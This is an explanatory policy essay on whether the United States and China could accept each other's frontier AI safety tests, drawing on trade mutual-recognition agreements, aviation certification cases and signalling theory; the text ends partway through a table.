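# Mutual recognition of AI safety commitments between rival states without a dominant power

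## Who tests frontier AI, and what recognition between states means

Mutual recognition of AI safety commitments is an arrangement in which states rely on one another's tests of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and on one another's promises about it, instead of checking everything themselves. US officials now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the phrase appears in the names of American offices. Mutual recognition is hardest between rivals with competing programmes, above all the United States and China. No state or international body has the power to define a safe model for both countries, settle their disagreements, or make the losing side comply.

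Suppose a state-backed Chinese laboratory reports that a new model has passed its tests for cyber and biological danger. US officials could accept the report, dismiss it, or repeat the tests if they can get the model. In April 2026, according to the US agency NIST, its testing centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese "open-weight" model that anyone can download and run. But outsiders can download such a model only after its release, when nobody can recall it. If a developer keeps a model on its own servers, outsiders cannot download it at all, and the laboratory's report may be the only evidence Washington has.

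In the reverse case, an American office tells Beijing that a new American model is safe to release. The leading American models are not open to download, so Chinese testers could not repeat the work in full. Chinese officials would want to know who ran the tests, who pays the testers, who can dismiss them, and whether they were free to publish a bad result. American officials would ask the same about the Chinese laboratory. At the end of 2026, neither government has very good answers.

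### Claims and commitments

A safety test, also called an evaluation, is a structured trial of whether a model has a dangerous ability or tendency, or whether its safeguards hold. Testing for abilities or tendencies requires a different set-up from testing safeguards. For US government tests, developers frequently supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Testers can then see abilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide.

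The Chinese laboratory's report is a safety claim, which is a statement of fact such as "this model was tested and stayed below the threshold". It is already true or false when the laboratory makes it. A safety commitment is a promise about future conduct, such as testing every model before release.

The accord that American AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is a commitment, which Trump called morally binding. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that the companies promised internal controls to track what their models can do, outside auditors, and an independent board to oversee the internal teams, and that they want the board to meet by 31 January 2027. Because the accord is a commitment, it could not be judged true or false in September, and outsiders can only watch whether the companies keep it. The administration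 has not said how it will monitor them, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A foreign government can see even less. A rival state needs evidence about only one test to accept a claim, but it needs continuing evidence to rely on a commitment.

### The American centre

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) tests frontier AI for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began in 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name in 2026. When it was first renamed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", by which he meant cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons,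 according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models.

It has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests, so it relies on voluntary agreements, first with Anthropic and OpenAI and, since May 2026, also with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The early agreements gave NIST access to major models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the testing, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

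No one in government has to act on what the centre finds, either. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the centre had apparently tested the model only days earlier. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, its results seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The US government can therefore stop a model without consulting the people who tested it.

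A second channel opened in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. National security agencies are to build a classified set of tests for cyber capability and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. This too is voluntary. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, notes that the order disclaims any mandatory licence or clearance. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside can then catch errors, and proposes federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as third-party assessors. Such assessors would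 help American readers of the results more than Chinese readers, who would still have no access to the method behind a classified test.

The centre never had much independence, and it lost some of that during 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation. In June the administration reportedly ordered the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

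The centre's reporting line has also moved. In October the administration was planning to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a CNA article citing the news site The Information. A month later two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the same story fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others expect closeness to the president to bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

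Both may turn out to be right, and the difference hardly matters to Beijing. The absence of a warning about a model carried a little information while the centre still published, but now carries none. The centre also has a second job that is hard to reconcile with its first. In 2025 Lutnick announced that it would guard American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation and ensure "US dominance of international AI standards" (quoted in Oduro 2025, *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*). A Chinese official therefore has some reason to treat its results as those of an interested party.

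### What the centre costs, and the British comparison

Published accounts put the centre's budget at either $10 million or $15 million a year, but the official figure is $10 million. Congress's explanatory statement for fiscal 2026, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, allots the centre "up to $10,000,000", which is a maximum and not a guaranteed amount. The centre received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. House members also cited the fiscal 2026 sum in their *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

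Two separate $15 million figures are easy to confuse. Transformer reaches the first by adding half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. The GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) described the loan as support for the growth of what was then the AI Safety Institute. The second figure is a proposal for fiscal 2027. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report* (2026) offers "up to $15,000,000", which would also have to cover a NIST grant programme on the security and location of AI chips. The Senate's counterpart, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November.

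A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law and allow it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. Cooperation with industry would still be voluntary under the bill, according to the summary in the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*.

The UK's AI Security Institute is far better funded than its American counterpart. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The ratios differ because the Associated Press uses an American budget of $10 million and Transformer uses $15 million. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

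The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, so law does not explain the difference in results. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none from the Americans. The institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and other agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, use its findings. Closeness to the head of government therefore does not by itself discredit a testing body. Outsiders can still see some of what the British testers find, but they can no longer see any of the American centre's findings.

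### The Chinese bodies

China has no single counterpart to either institute, although one organisation describes itself that way. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025 on the margins of the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, found that it was a coalition of existing institutions whose main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government. As of June 2025 it did not test models. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. Prominent people involved include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Its leaders credibly claim official support, though the exact relationship is unclear.

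Some of its members do, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The report in the opening example would come from a body of this kind. Their tests range from checking for outputs the government considers harmful to China's image to checking whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of this work is sometimes hard to judge. An American official who reads that a model "passed its safety tests" would first have to find out which sort of test the laboratory meant.

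Legal power lies instead with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under the interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service capable of shaping opinion. Neither the US nor the UK testing system has a comparable requirement. But China's requirement does not cover models that a company uses only internally, and the assessments have dealt largely with the content of a model's answers, including political content. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, covers a broader range of risks, but it is guidance that developers have no legal duty to follow.

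CAISI tests models for cyberattack and pathogen risks but cannot hold back a launch. The Chinese regulator can, though mostly on grounds that have little to do with those risks.

### Two meanings of recognition

"Recognition" between states can mean two things, and a government may grant one and withhold the other. Test recognition is one state's acceptance of another's test result or certificate in place of its own test. Status recognition is one state's acceptance of another as an equal with its own standing. Washington might accept a Shanghai laboratory's result on some narrow point because the method is sound, and still deny Beijing an equal say over the rules. Status recognition can also occur without test recognition. When Trump and Xi agreed in 2026 that AI needed safeguards, each treated the other as someone whose agreement counted, and no test result was involved. CnAISDA is mostly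 a matter of status recognition. Singer and colleagues think Beijing backs it largely out of a wish to take part in global discussions, and a foreign government that includes CnAISDA in them gets no evaluation in return. The two kinds of recognition affect each other. If one state's laboratories had to submit to inspection while the other's results were accepted on trust, the inspected state could well see misrecognition, which is being recognised as something other or less than one claims to be, and refuse a technically sound arrangement.

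### What a dominant power would do

A dominant power here means a state that can set the common standard, settle disputes over it and make others comply. "Without a dominant power" means that nobody does these things for the United States and China together. The opening example shows where each would be needed.

Somebody has to set the standard for passing a test, including how much help with a pathogen is too much, and what tools and how many attempts testers should give the model. The US government has declared that it wants to dominate international AI standards, but it may not be able to, and China writes its own.

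Suppose the two governments did agree on a threshold, and American testers then repeated a Chinese test and got a worse result. The Chinese laboratory may have been careless, the Americans may have used better tools, or one side may be lying. Inside the United States, the director of the NSA can settle such a dispute for the models that Order 14409 covers. No court or inspectorate has that authority over both countries, so each government would have to judge a dispute in which it had a stake.

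Finally, even if everyone accepted that the model had failed, somebody would have to keep it out of use. The Commerce Department could do that to Anthropic, an American company under American law, but it cannot take a Chinese model off Chinese servers. It can penalize China for running the model, but China can decide to accept the penalties. Dominance in the sense used here therefore requires more than being stronger. The United States is ahead of China in frontier AI and still cannot perform any of the three functions over it.

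## Accepting another country's tests: mutual recognition agreements

Governments already rely on one another's tests for medicines, radio equipment and ships' gear, usually under a treaty called a mutual recognition agreement. Exporters ask for these treaties because meeting two sets of requirements is expensive. Most agreements cover only the tests of whether a product meets a country's rules, not the rules themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Transatlantic Regulatory Cooperation* cites a trade association's example of an American manufacturer that used 100 unique parts, spent an extra $42 million and assigned 130 more people to make one light truck saleable in Europe, without making it any safer. An agreement to accept American tests would not have saved that money, because it was spent on redesigning the truck to fit European rules.

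### What one state can accept from another

Test recognition requires a state to drop a test of its own. If American officials read a Chinese report on a model and then rerun the whole test, the two governments have only exchanged information. Harmonisation, in which both states adopt one shared rule, makes recognition easier, but each state can still insist on testing every product itself. Equivalence is a finding that another state's different rules or tests achieve the same level of protection. Such a finding is often why a state stops testing, but it is not always necessary, because a foreign laboratory can test against the accepting state's own rules.

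Suppose a Chinese laboratory has tested a model for its ability to help someone make a pathogen. Washington could accept any of the following, listed from least to most.

| What Washington accepts | What it takes on trust | What it still does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data, such as the full record of the model's answers | The record is genuine and complete | Scores the answers and decides what they mean |
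| One test result | The laboratory also ran and scored this test properly | Decides whether the result is good enough |
| A testing laboratory | The laboratory will stay competent and honest in every test of an agreed kind | Sets the requirement and decides on each model |
| A certificate | The certifier applied the American requirement correctly | Sets the requirement and keeps the power to act in an emergency |
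| A whole regulatory system | Chinese rules, and Chinese enforcement of them, protect Americans well enough | Little beyond emergency action |

The last step is the largest, because Washington would give up its own rule as well as its own test. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, point out that states have more choice about rules than about enforcement. They can agree on a single set of rules, fully accept each other's, or settle somewhere in between. A world agency for testing and enforcement is unlikely, so states either do their own checks or accept each other's.

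### Cassis de Dijon and "managed" recognition

The European Union has gone furthest towards accepting whole systems, prompted by a court ruling. German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25 per cent alcohol, which kept out cassis, a weaker French blackcurrant liqueur. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not justify this as consumer protection, since a label would protect consumers with less harm to trade. Under the Cassis de Dijon principle, a product lawfully on sale in one member state may in general be sold in the others, even where their rules differ. A state can still refuse for a strong enough reason, such as public health. *Regulatory Trust in EU Free Movement Law* describes the later case law as a balance between trust and distrust.

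France and Germany had both accepted the court's authority before the dispute arose, but the United States and China have no such court. The closest equivalent in world trade has been the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which ruled in 1998 that the EU had to accept hormone-treated American beef. The EU kept its ban and put up with American retaliatory tariffs.

Political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis and law professor Gregory Shaffer call what states do in practice "managed" mutual recognition. The importing state hands authority over a product to the exporting state, but only on agreed terms. The exporting state must first show that its system is compatible. The agreement covers only named products or tests and can leave out the most dangerous ones, and the importing state can revoke its recognition. Nicolaïdis and Shaffer add that governments usually disagree seriously about what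 counts as compatible, and that the assessment is often highly political.

A mutual recognition agreement requires some trust beforehand, which is difficult for rivals. The legal scholar Gareth Davies observes that people usually treat trust as a precondition of mutual recognition, while harmonised legislation produces trust. If Davies is right, two states that distrust each other should write a common test procedure before they negotiate accepting each other's results.

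Nicolaïdis also thinks the market rule has a political counterpart, because accepting a foreign rule implies that the people who made it are fit to govern something that affects us. Nicolaïdis (2007) argues that mutual recognition began in Europe as a regulatory practice, became a way of governing, and then became a political principle about how peoples treat one another. Her symbol of its denial is the "Polish plumber", a figure from the 2005 French debate over a proposed EU services law, whose opponents feared that Polish tradesmen would work in France under Polish rules. She sees such conflicts of interest as part of broader conflicts of identity. Nicolaidis (2017), in *Mutual recognition*, interprets Brexit as partly a loss of the same ethos.

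The argument's link between recognizing a country's tests and recognizing its status is weak. A French plumber could oppose the law to protect his income and still think well of Poles. States also accept goods every day from countries they don't admire. Refusal is more likely to look like an insult when a state rejects a rival's test but accepts a similar one from a friend. The state would then have to persuade the rival that it had technical reasons for treating the tests differently.

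### How an agreement works

The 1998 *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the European Community and the United States has a general framework and six annexes, which cover telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices disturb one another electrically), electrical safety, recreational craft, the manufacture of medicines, and medical devices. Laboratories on each side test products against the other side's rules, and the other side's authorities accept the results. Unless an annex provides otherwise, neither side accepts the other's standards as equivalent to its own.

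Each side first names authorities that can designate, monitor, suspend and remove testing bodies on its own territory. For American laboratories that test radio equipment, this authority is NIST, which also houses CAISI. Designating authorities commonly rely on accreditation, in which an outside assessor examines a laboratory's staff, equipment and methods against a published standard. The government then proposes the laboratory to the other side, which has 60 days to confirm or oppose it and can ask for another 30 to check evidence. If the other side provides documents to contest the laboratory's competence, the laboratory stays off the list, though a joint committee can order a closer examination.

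Once a laboratory is on the list, the other side must accept its results for the agreed kinds of test. The laboratory's home authority must keep auditing it, and officials from the other side may join the audits if both governments consent.

Under Article 15, the safeguard clause, a regulator can immediately recall a product or ban its import if it finds that the product may endanger people, even if the product is certified. The regulator doesn't need anyone's permission, but it must tell its counterpart within 15 days and give reasons.

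A government that loses confidence in a laboratory sends a written objection giving its reasons, and the laboratory gets a chance to answer. If the sectoral committee does not resolve the dispute within 10 days, the dispute goes to the joint committee. If that committee does not decide within another 10 days, the objecting government can have the laboratory suspended until the two governments agree otherwise. Under Article 16, either side may also suspend its obligations under a whole annex, for example when it has lost market access because the other side failed to keep the agreement.

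Each side has one vote in the joint committee, which decides unanimously and so cannot overrule either side. The drafters therefore set a default for deadlock, under which a laboratory's new results do not count while the two governments disagree about its competence. Two states can run this arrangement with no judge above them, but it also lets a government with weak or invented doubts block a laboratory's new results, at least for a time.

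### How the 1998 annexes fared

The annexes on telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility came into use. USTR's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* include decisions listing testing bodies under both annexes. Laboratories in these fields mostly measure physical quantities against numerical limits, so the two sides had relatively little to interpret.

The annex on electrical safety failed. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, did not rely on European authorities' on-site assessments of their own laboratories. After numerous consultations, the EU suspended all its obligations under the annex. In its *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003), the Council of the European Union accused the United States of failing to follow the agreed procedures and to maintain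 authorities able to carry out the annex.

The two sides also disagreed about when to test products. OSHA requires employers to use electrical equipment that a nationally recognised laboratory has already tested and certified. The EU system lets manufacturers declare that their products comply, and the authorities check after sale. Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU’s electrical safety system* reports that OSHA considered adopting the European method and refused in December 2010, calling its own system reliable and cost-effective. OSHA had legal power over the equipment and would not carry out the agreement that trade negotiators had signed.

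The medicines annex took almost two decades. It covered factory inspections under "good manufacturing practice", the rules on how companies must make drugs. According to Arnold & Porter's *Impact of the EU-US Mutual Recognition Agreement on Pharmaceutical Product Inspections* (2017), the 1998 text contained two definitions of that phrase, so the parties had not agreed on a single description of what inspectors should look for. The original annex gave each side three years to assess whether the other's system was equivalent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed a plan for its assessments by about July 1998, but its staff began preparing one only in January 1999 because they were busy with related work, according to *Mutual Recognition Agreement*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

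Two harder problems remained. The sides disagreed over how to protect companies' confidential information, and the FDA doubted whether every national authority in the EU was competent, according to the trade publication PharmTech. European law set the general requirements, but countries had some discretion in applying them, so the FDA decided to assess each authority separately. From 2014, it sent experts to watch European officials audit all 28 national inspectorates (Abdoo 2019, *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*). It also arranged confidentiality commitments with each regulator and examined how each regulator prevented conflicts of interest.

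The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) describes what followed. The EU confirmed the FDA's capability in June 2017. That November, the FDA recognised the authorities of Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain and Sweden. It recognised Germany's in June 2019 and Slovakia's, the last, that July. European importers could not stop retesting American medicines for human use until then. Veterinary medicines followed from 2023, and the FDA finished assessing the authorities responsible for them in May 2026.

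The recognition still has gaps, and the arrangement is one of the purest examples of managed recognition. According to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, recognition of Malta excludes sterile medicines, and recognition of Slovakia covers only certain active ingredients for oral drugs. Human vaccines remain outside the arrangement, and both sides reserve the right to inspect any factory themselves.

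By December 2019 the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading its partners' reports, according to Abdoo, an FDA official. This passes the test for recognition, because American inspectors had stopped doing some work. It is harder to say whether medicines stayed as safe. Abdoo notes that the US National Academies had studied similar agreements around the world and found surprisingly little data on their successes and problems.

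Nicolaidis and Shaffer report that by 2004 the European Commission had concluded from the 1998 agreement that "traditional" agreements, in which laboratories test against two unaligned sets of standards, had proved unattainable. It preferred "enhanced" agreements, which rest on common or equivalent standards. An EU-US agreement on marine equipment, which the Council approved that year in its *Council Decision of 21 April 2004 on the conclusion of an Agreement* (2004), rested on international maritime rules. Golberg, in *Giving Regulatory Cooperation a Reality Check*, counts marine equipment and aviation among the sectors with positive results and the 1998 agreement among the disappointments. The verdict was a little too harsh, given the results in telecommunications. Even so, these mixed results came between allies with functioning regulators, a great deal of trade, and no fear that the other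 side's inspectors were spies.

### Aircraft: the 737 MAX and the C919

Aviation is a closer test because the United States and China have had a treaty since 2005 that lets each country's regulator draw on the other's work when approving an aircraft. The regulator in the country where the aircraft is designed issues a type certificate, which approves the design. Other regulators then "validate" the certificate, usually by examining selected points and accepting the rest. For many years, regulators in most of the world gave great weight to certificates from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

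The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and other regulators followed. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grounded it on 12 March. The FAA still said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, but grounded it the next day.

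China had acted on suspicion, before investigators could explain the crashes, and it was right. It used the same kind of emergency power that Article 15 of the 1998 agreement preserves. The case also shows that when many states rely on one regulator, they all inherit its mistakes, a risk of recognition that trade negotiators seldom discuss. If Washington and Beijing accepted one laboratory's finding on a dangerous model, a flaw in the laboratory's method would give both the same wrong answer.

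After the crashes, other regulators no longer treated the American decision as final. The FAA cleared the modified aircraft in November 2020. EASA ran its own test flights and cleared it in January 2021 on slightly different terms, which explicitly allowed pilots, for example, to silence a persistent stall warning. China approved it in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. By then relations between Washington and Beijing were poor, and outsiders could not tell how much of the delay was caution about the aircraft and how much was pressure on the United States.

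The C919, a single-aisle airliner from China's state aircraft maker, Comac, presents the same problem with the roles reversed. It has carried passengers in China since 2023 under a Chinese certificate, but EASA is redoing much of the certification work. EASA's pilots have put the aircraft through stalls and spins near Shanghai. They were finishing in July 2026 and had found no serious hardware problems, according to Chen (2026), *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*. Chen's anonymous sources warned that approval was still not imminent. Flight tests belong to the third of four stages, and EASA's director had estimated in 2025 that certification would take three to six years.

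Comac and the airlines have given EASA extensive past and live operating data on the C919, including maintenance records from the first aircraft in service, according to Βασιλούδης's *Οι δοκιμές της ΕΕ για το κινεζικό επιβατικό αεροσκάφος C919 επιταχύνονται*, which cites an article in the South China Morning Post. EASA is accepting raw data, the lowest level of recognition, and making its own judgement. A Chinese official might find that humiliating, but a regulator that had just learned from the 737 MAX not to rely on a certificate would have good reason to do it anyway.

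China's aviation regulator reportedly responded by holding back, for several months, the approvals that Airbus aircraft need to enter service in China, apparently to push EASA on the C919 (Noude, 2026, *Le C919 contre l'A320*, citing Bloomberg). NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) gives the same explanation for the delays. If the reports are accurate, China treated safety approvals as something to trade. That damages the credibility of its approval decisions, because foreign regulators can no longer be sure that a Chinese refusal is about safety.

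In November 2026 the US House select committee on China proposed barring the FAA from certifying any Chinese-made airliner. *Над китайским самолетом COMAC C919 сгущаются тучи* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the committee's reasons included state support for Comac and China's failure to publish a final report on the crash of a China Eastern Boeing 737 in 2022. Unlike the subsidies, the missing report bears on safety, because a state that withholds bad news gives others little reason to trust the favourable results it does publish. Comac had not applied for American certification and was still dealing only with EASA.

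Third countries still look to Western regulators. An executive of Malaysia Aviation Group said that Western certification would increase the C919's opportunities (Chen, 2026, *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred*). EASA and the FAA cannot give orders to a Malaysian airline, but their reputation gives them some of the power a dominant state would have to set the standard.

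### What a frontier AI agreement would need

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets an assessment body from outside the EU do the work of a "notified body", an independent assessor that must check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. The foreign body's home country must have an agreement with the EU, and the body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The 1998 agreement has the same design, in which listed bodies test against the importer's rules.

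It does not apply to frontier AI. The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, under which developers of the most capable models evaluate their own systems, supervised by the European Commission's AI Office. No notified body certifies frontier models, so there is no certifying role for a foreign laboratory to take on.

In *Looking Ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose an arrangement better suited to these models. The AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute would recognise each other's evaluation results and align their methods so that each could accept the other's measurement of a risk. Each would keep its own threshold for how much risk is too much. Separating measurement from threshold is useful for rivals too, since Beijing could accept an American figure for how much a model helps an attacker without accepting the American view of what is tolerable.

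Mutual recognition was only an idea even between these two friendly bodies when Thurnherr and colleagues wrote. The British institute had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none. They also advised each side to work separately on tests that need sensitive information or special access to a model. Tests for biological and cyber dangers often need both, so even these partners might run them separately. Those are the tests for which Washington and Beijing would most want to rely on each other.

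The most basic condition for an agreement between the United States and China is that each state has a required test it can waive in favor of the other's. The United States does not require a test before a frontier model is released. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by voluntary agreement, and nobody has to act on its findings, so accepting Chinese results instead would change very little. China does require an assessment of AI services offered to the public, but it mostly covers a model's answers and their political content, which an American laboratory would be poorly suited to judge.

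Each government would also have to write down a requirement it was willing to show the other, because a Chinese laboratory cannot test against the classified American threshold for cyber capability. Both would need an authority with the power to designate laboratories and remove them. The agencies that control releases would have to be bound by the results, or the agreement would fail as the electrical safety annex did. Officials would have to observe each other's laboratories at work, as the FDA observed European audits. That took the FDA five years, even though factories and methods changed slowly, whereas an assessment of an AI testing laboratory could be out of date within months. Recognition would also require that a given score mean the same thing in both countries.

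Trade agreements also rely on each country being able to block goods at its border. If the FDA distrusts a European factory, it can protect Americans by keeping the factory's medicines out. Beijing could refuse an American laboratory's certificate and block the model in China, but the model would still run in American data centres, where people could use it to attack Chinese networks or design a pathogen that spreads to China. Refusing recognition protects the doubting state only if the other state would hold the model back to avoid losing something it wants, such as market access. Market access might not be enough if holding the model back means giving up a lead in frontier AI.

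## When a rival's safety promise or report is credible

A government that cannot stop a rival's AI model from doing harm across the border has to decide how far to believe the rival's reports and promises about the model's safety. A report is credible if the rival would be unlikely to make it if it were false. A promise is credible if keeping it will still be in the rival's interest when the time comes to act on it. Neither test requires goodwill, so a government can apply both to a state it dislikes.

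A report can also be true without being credible. Suppose a Chinese laboratory tests a model thoroughly, finds nothing wrong and reports that the model passed. A laboratory whose model had failed would like to publish the same report. If nothing would stop it from doing so, rivals have no more reason to believe the honest laboratory than the dishonest one.

Whether a government keeps a safety commitment depends less on its sincerity when it made the promise than on its interests when it has to act. A government may sincerely promise in March to test every model before release, then find in October that a test would delay it by two months while its rival catches up.

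### Cheap talk, costly signals and reputation

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. Such a message can still be informative. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a collision, so each can believe the other's hand signal. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows with a mathematical model that cheap talk can convey more detail when the two sides' interests are closer, and conveys nothing when they are far enough apart. A warning that a runaway AI agent is attacking hospitals in both countries is like the drivers' signals, because both states want the agent stopped. A state's claim that its own best model is safe is harder to believe, because the state gains from being believed whether or not the model is safe.

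The economist Thomas Schelling asked in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can make a promise believable when they would gain by breaking it. In one example, a kidnapper wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim can swear to keep silent, but once free he will have every reason to talk. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess a crime to the kidnapper, or commit one in front of him, which the kidnapper could reveal if the victim talked. A state could similarly bind itself with a law that lets its courts block the release of an untested model, provided the courts can defy the government in practice.

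The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government "sinks costs" when it takes a loss in advance, whatever happens later. It "ties its hands" when it arranges to take a loss only if it breaks its word, for instance by making the promise in front of voters who would punish a retreat. A large new testing centre is a sunk cost, but a state that planned to hide its results could build one too. A signal separates honest states from dishonest ones only if sending it hurts the dishonest ones more. Allowing foreign observers at the tests would meet that condition, because they would do serious damage to a cheating laboratory but only inconvenience an honest one.

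In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd argues that when two states fear each other, one can reassure the other by making a concession that an aggressive state would find too risky. The state making the concession must still be able to survive if its rival takes advantage of it. One of his cases is Mikhail Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without demanding anything in return.

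The nearest thing to such a gesture in frontier AI came from a company, Anthropic, which announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model to the public. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts that Anthropic instead let selected organisations use Mythos to strengthen their defences. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Holding back a product is costly, which made the claim that Mythos was dangerous credible. But the decision could not reassure Beijing about American intentions, because a country that wanted to keep a cyber weapon for itself and its friends would have done the same.

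Reputation gives states that deal with each other for years a further reason to keep their word. Suppose continued cooperation is worth *v* a year to a government, and breaking a promise would bring it a one-time gain, *g*, but end the cooperation from the following year. If *p* is the chance that the relationship would otherwise last from one year to the next, the government stands to lose cooperation worth *v* × *p*/(1 − *p*), and it keeps the promise only if *g* is smaller than that. The loss is equivalent to nine years' cooperation when *p* is 0.9, but only one year's when *p* is 0.5.

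*US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, warned in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Under the formula, a government that believes this gains more from breaking a promise that could decide the race than from any future cooperation, and it will expect its rival to make the same calculation. Governments may still keep smaller promises, such as answering a hotline, to protect their reputations.

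Scholars disagree about how much a state's reputation matters, even in ordinary crises. Daryl Press concluded in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge an opponent's threats by its present power and interests and pay little attention to its record. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Both works study military threats. A record of safety reports might matter more, because a false report can come to light when the model it describes causes harm.

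### How much a clean report is worth

A clean report leaves some doubt even if everyone behaves well. Suppose American officials think there is a 20% chance that a new Chinese model is dangerous, and the laboratory's test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the test doesn't flag the model, there is still about a 5% chance that it is dangerous. The starting figures are invented, but the same calculation works with others.

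Among 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. The test would flag 160 of the dangerous models and 80 of the safe ones. An honest laboratory would report the remaining 760 as clean, and 40 of those would be dangerous. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 40/760, or 5.3%.

Now suppose the laboratory hides half its bad results by reporting them as clean. That adds 80 dangerous models and 40 safe ones to the clean reports, so 120 of the 880 models reported as clean are dangerous. If it hides every bad result, it reports all 1,000 models as clean and the officials learn nothing.

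| Bad results hidden | Dangerous models reported clean | Safe models reported clean | Chance that a "clean" model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 720 | 40/760 = 5.3% |
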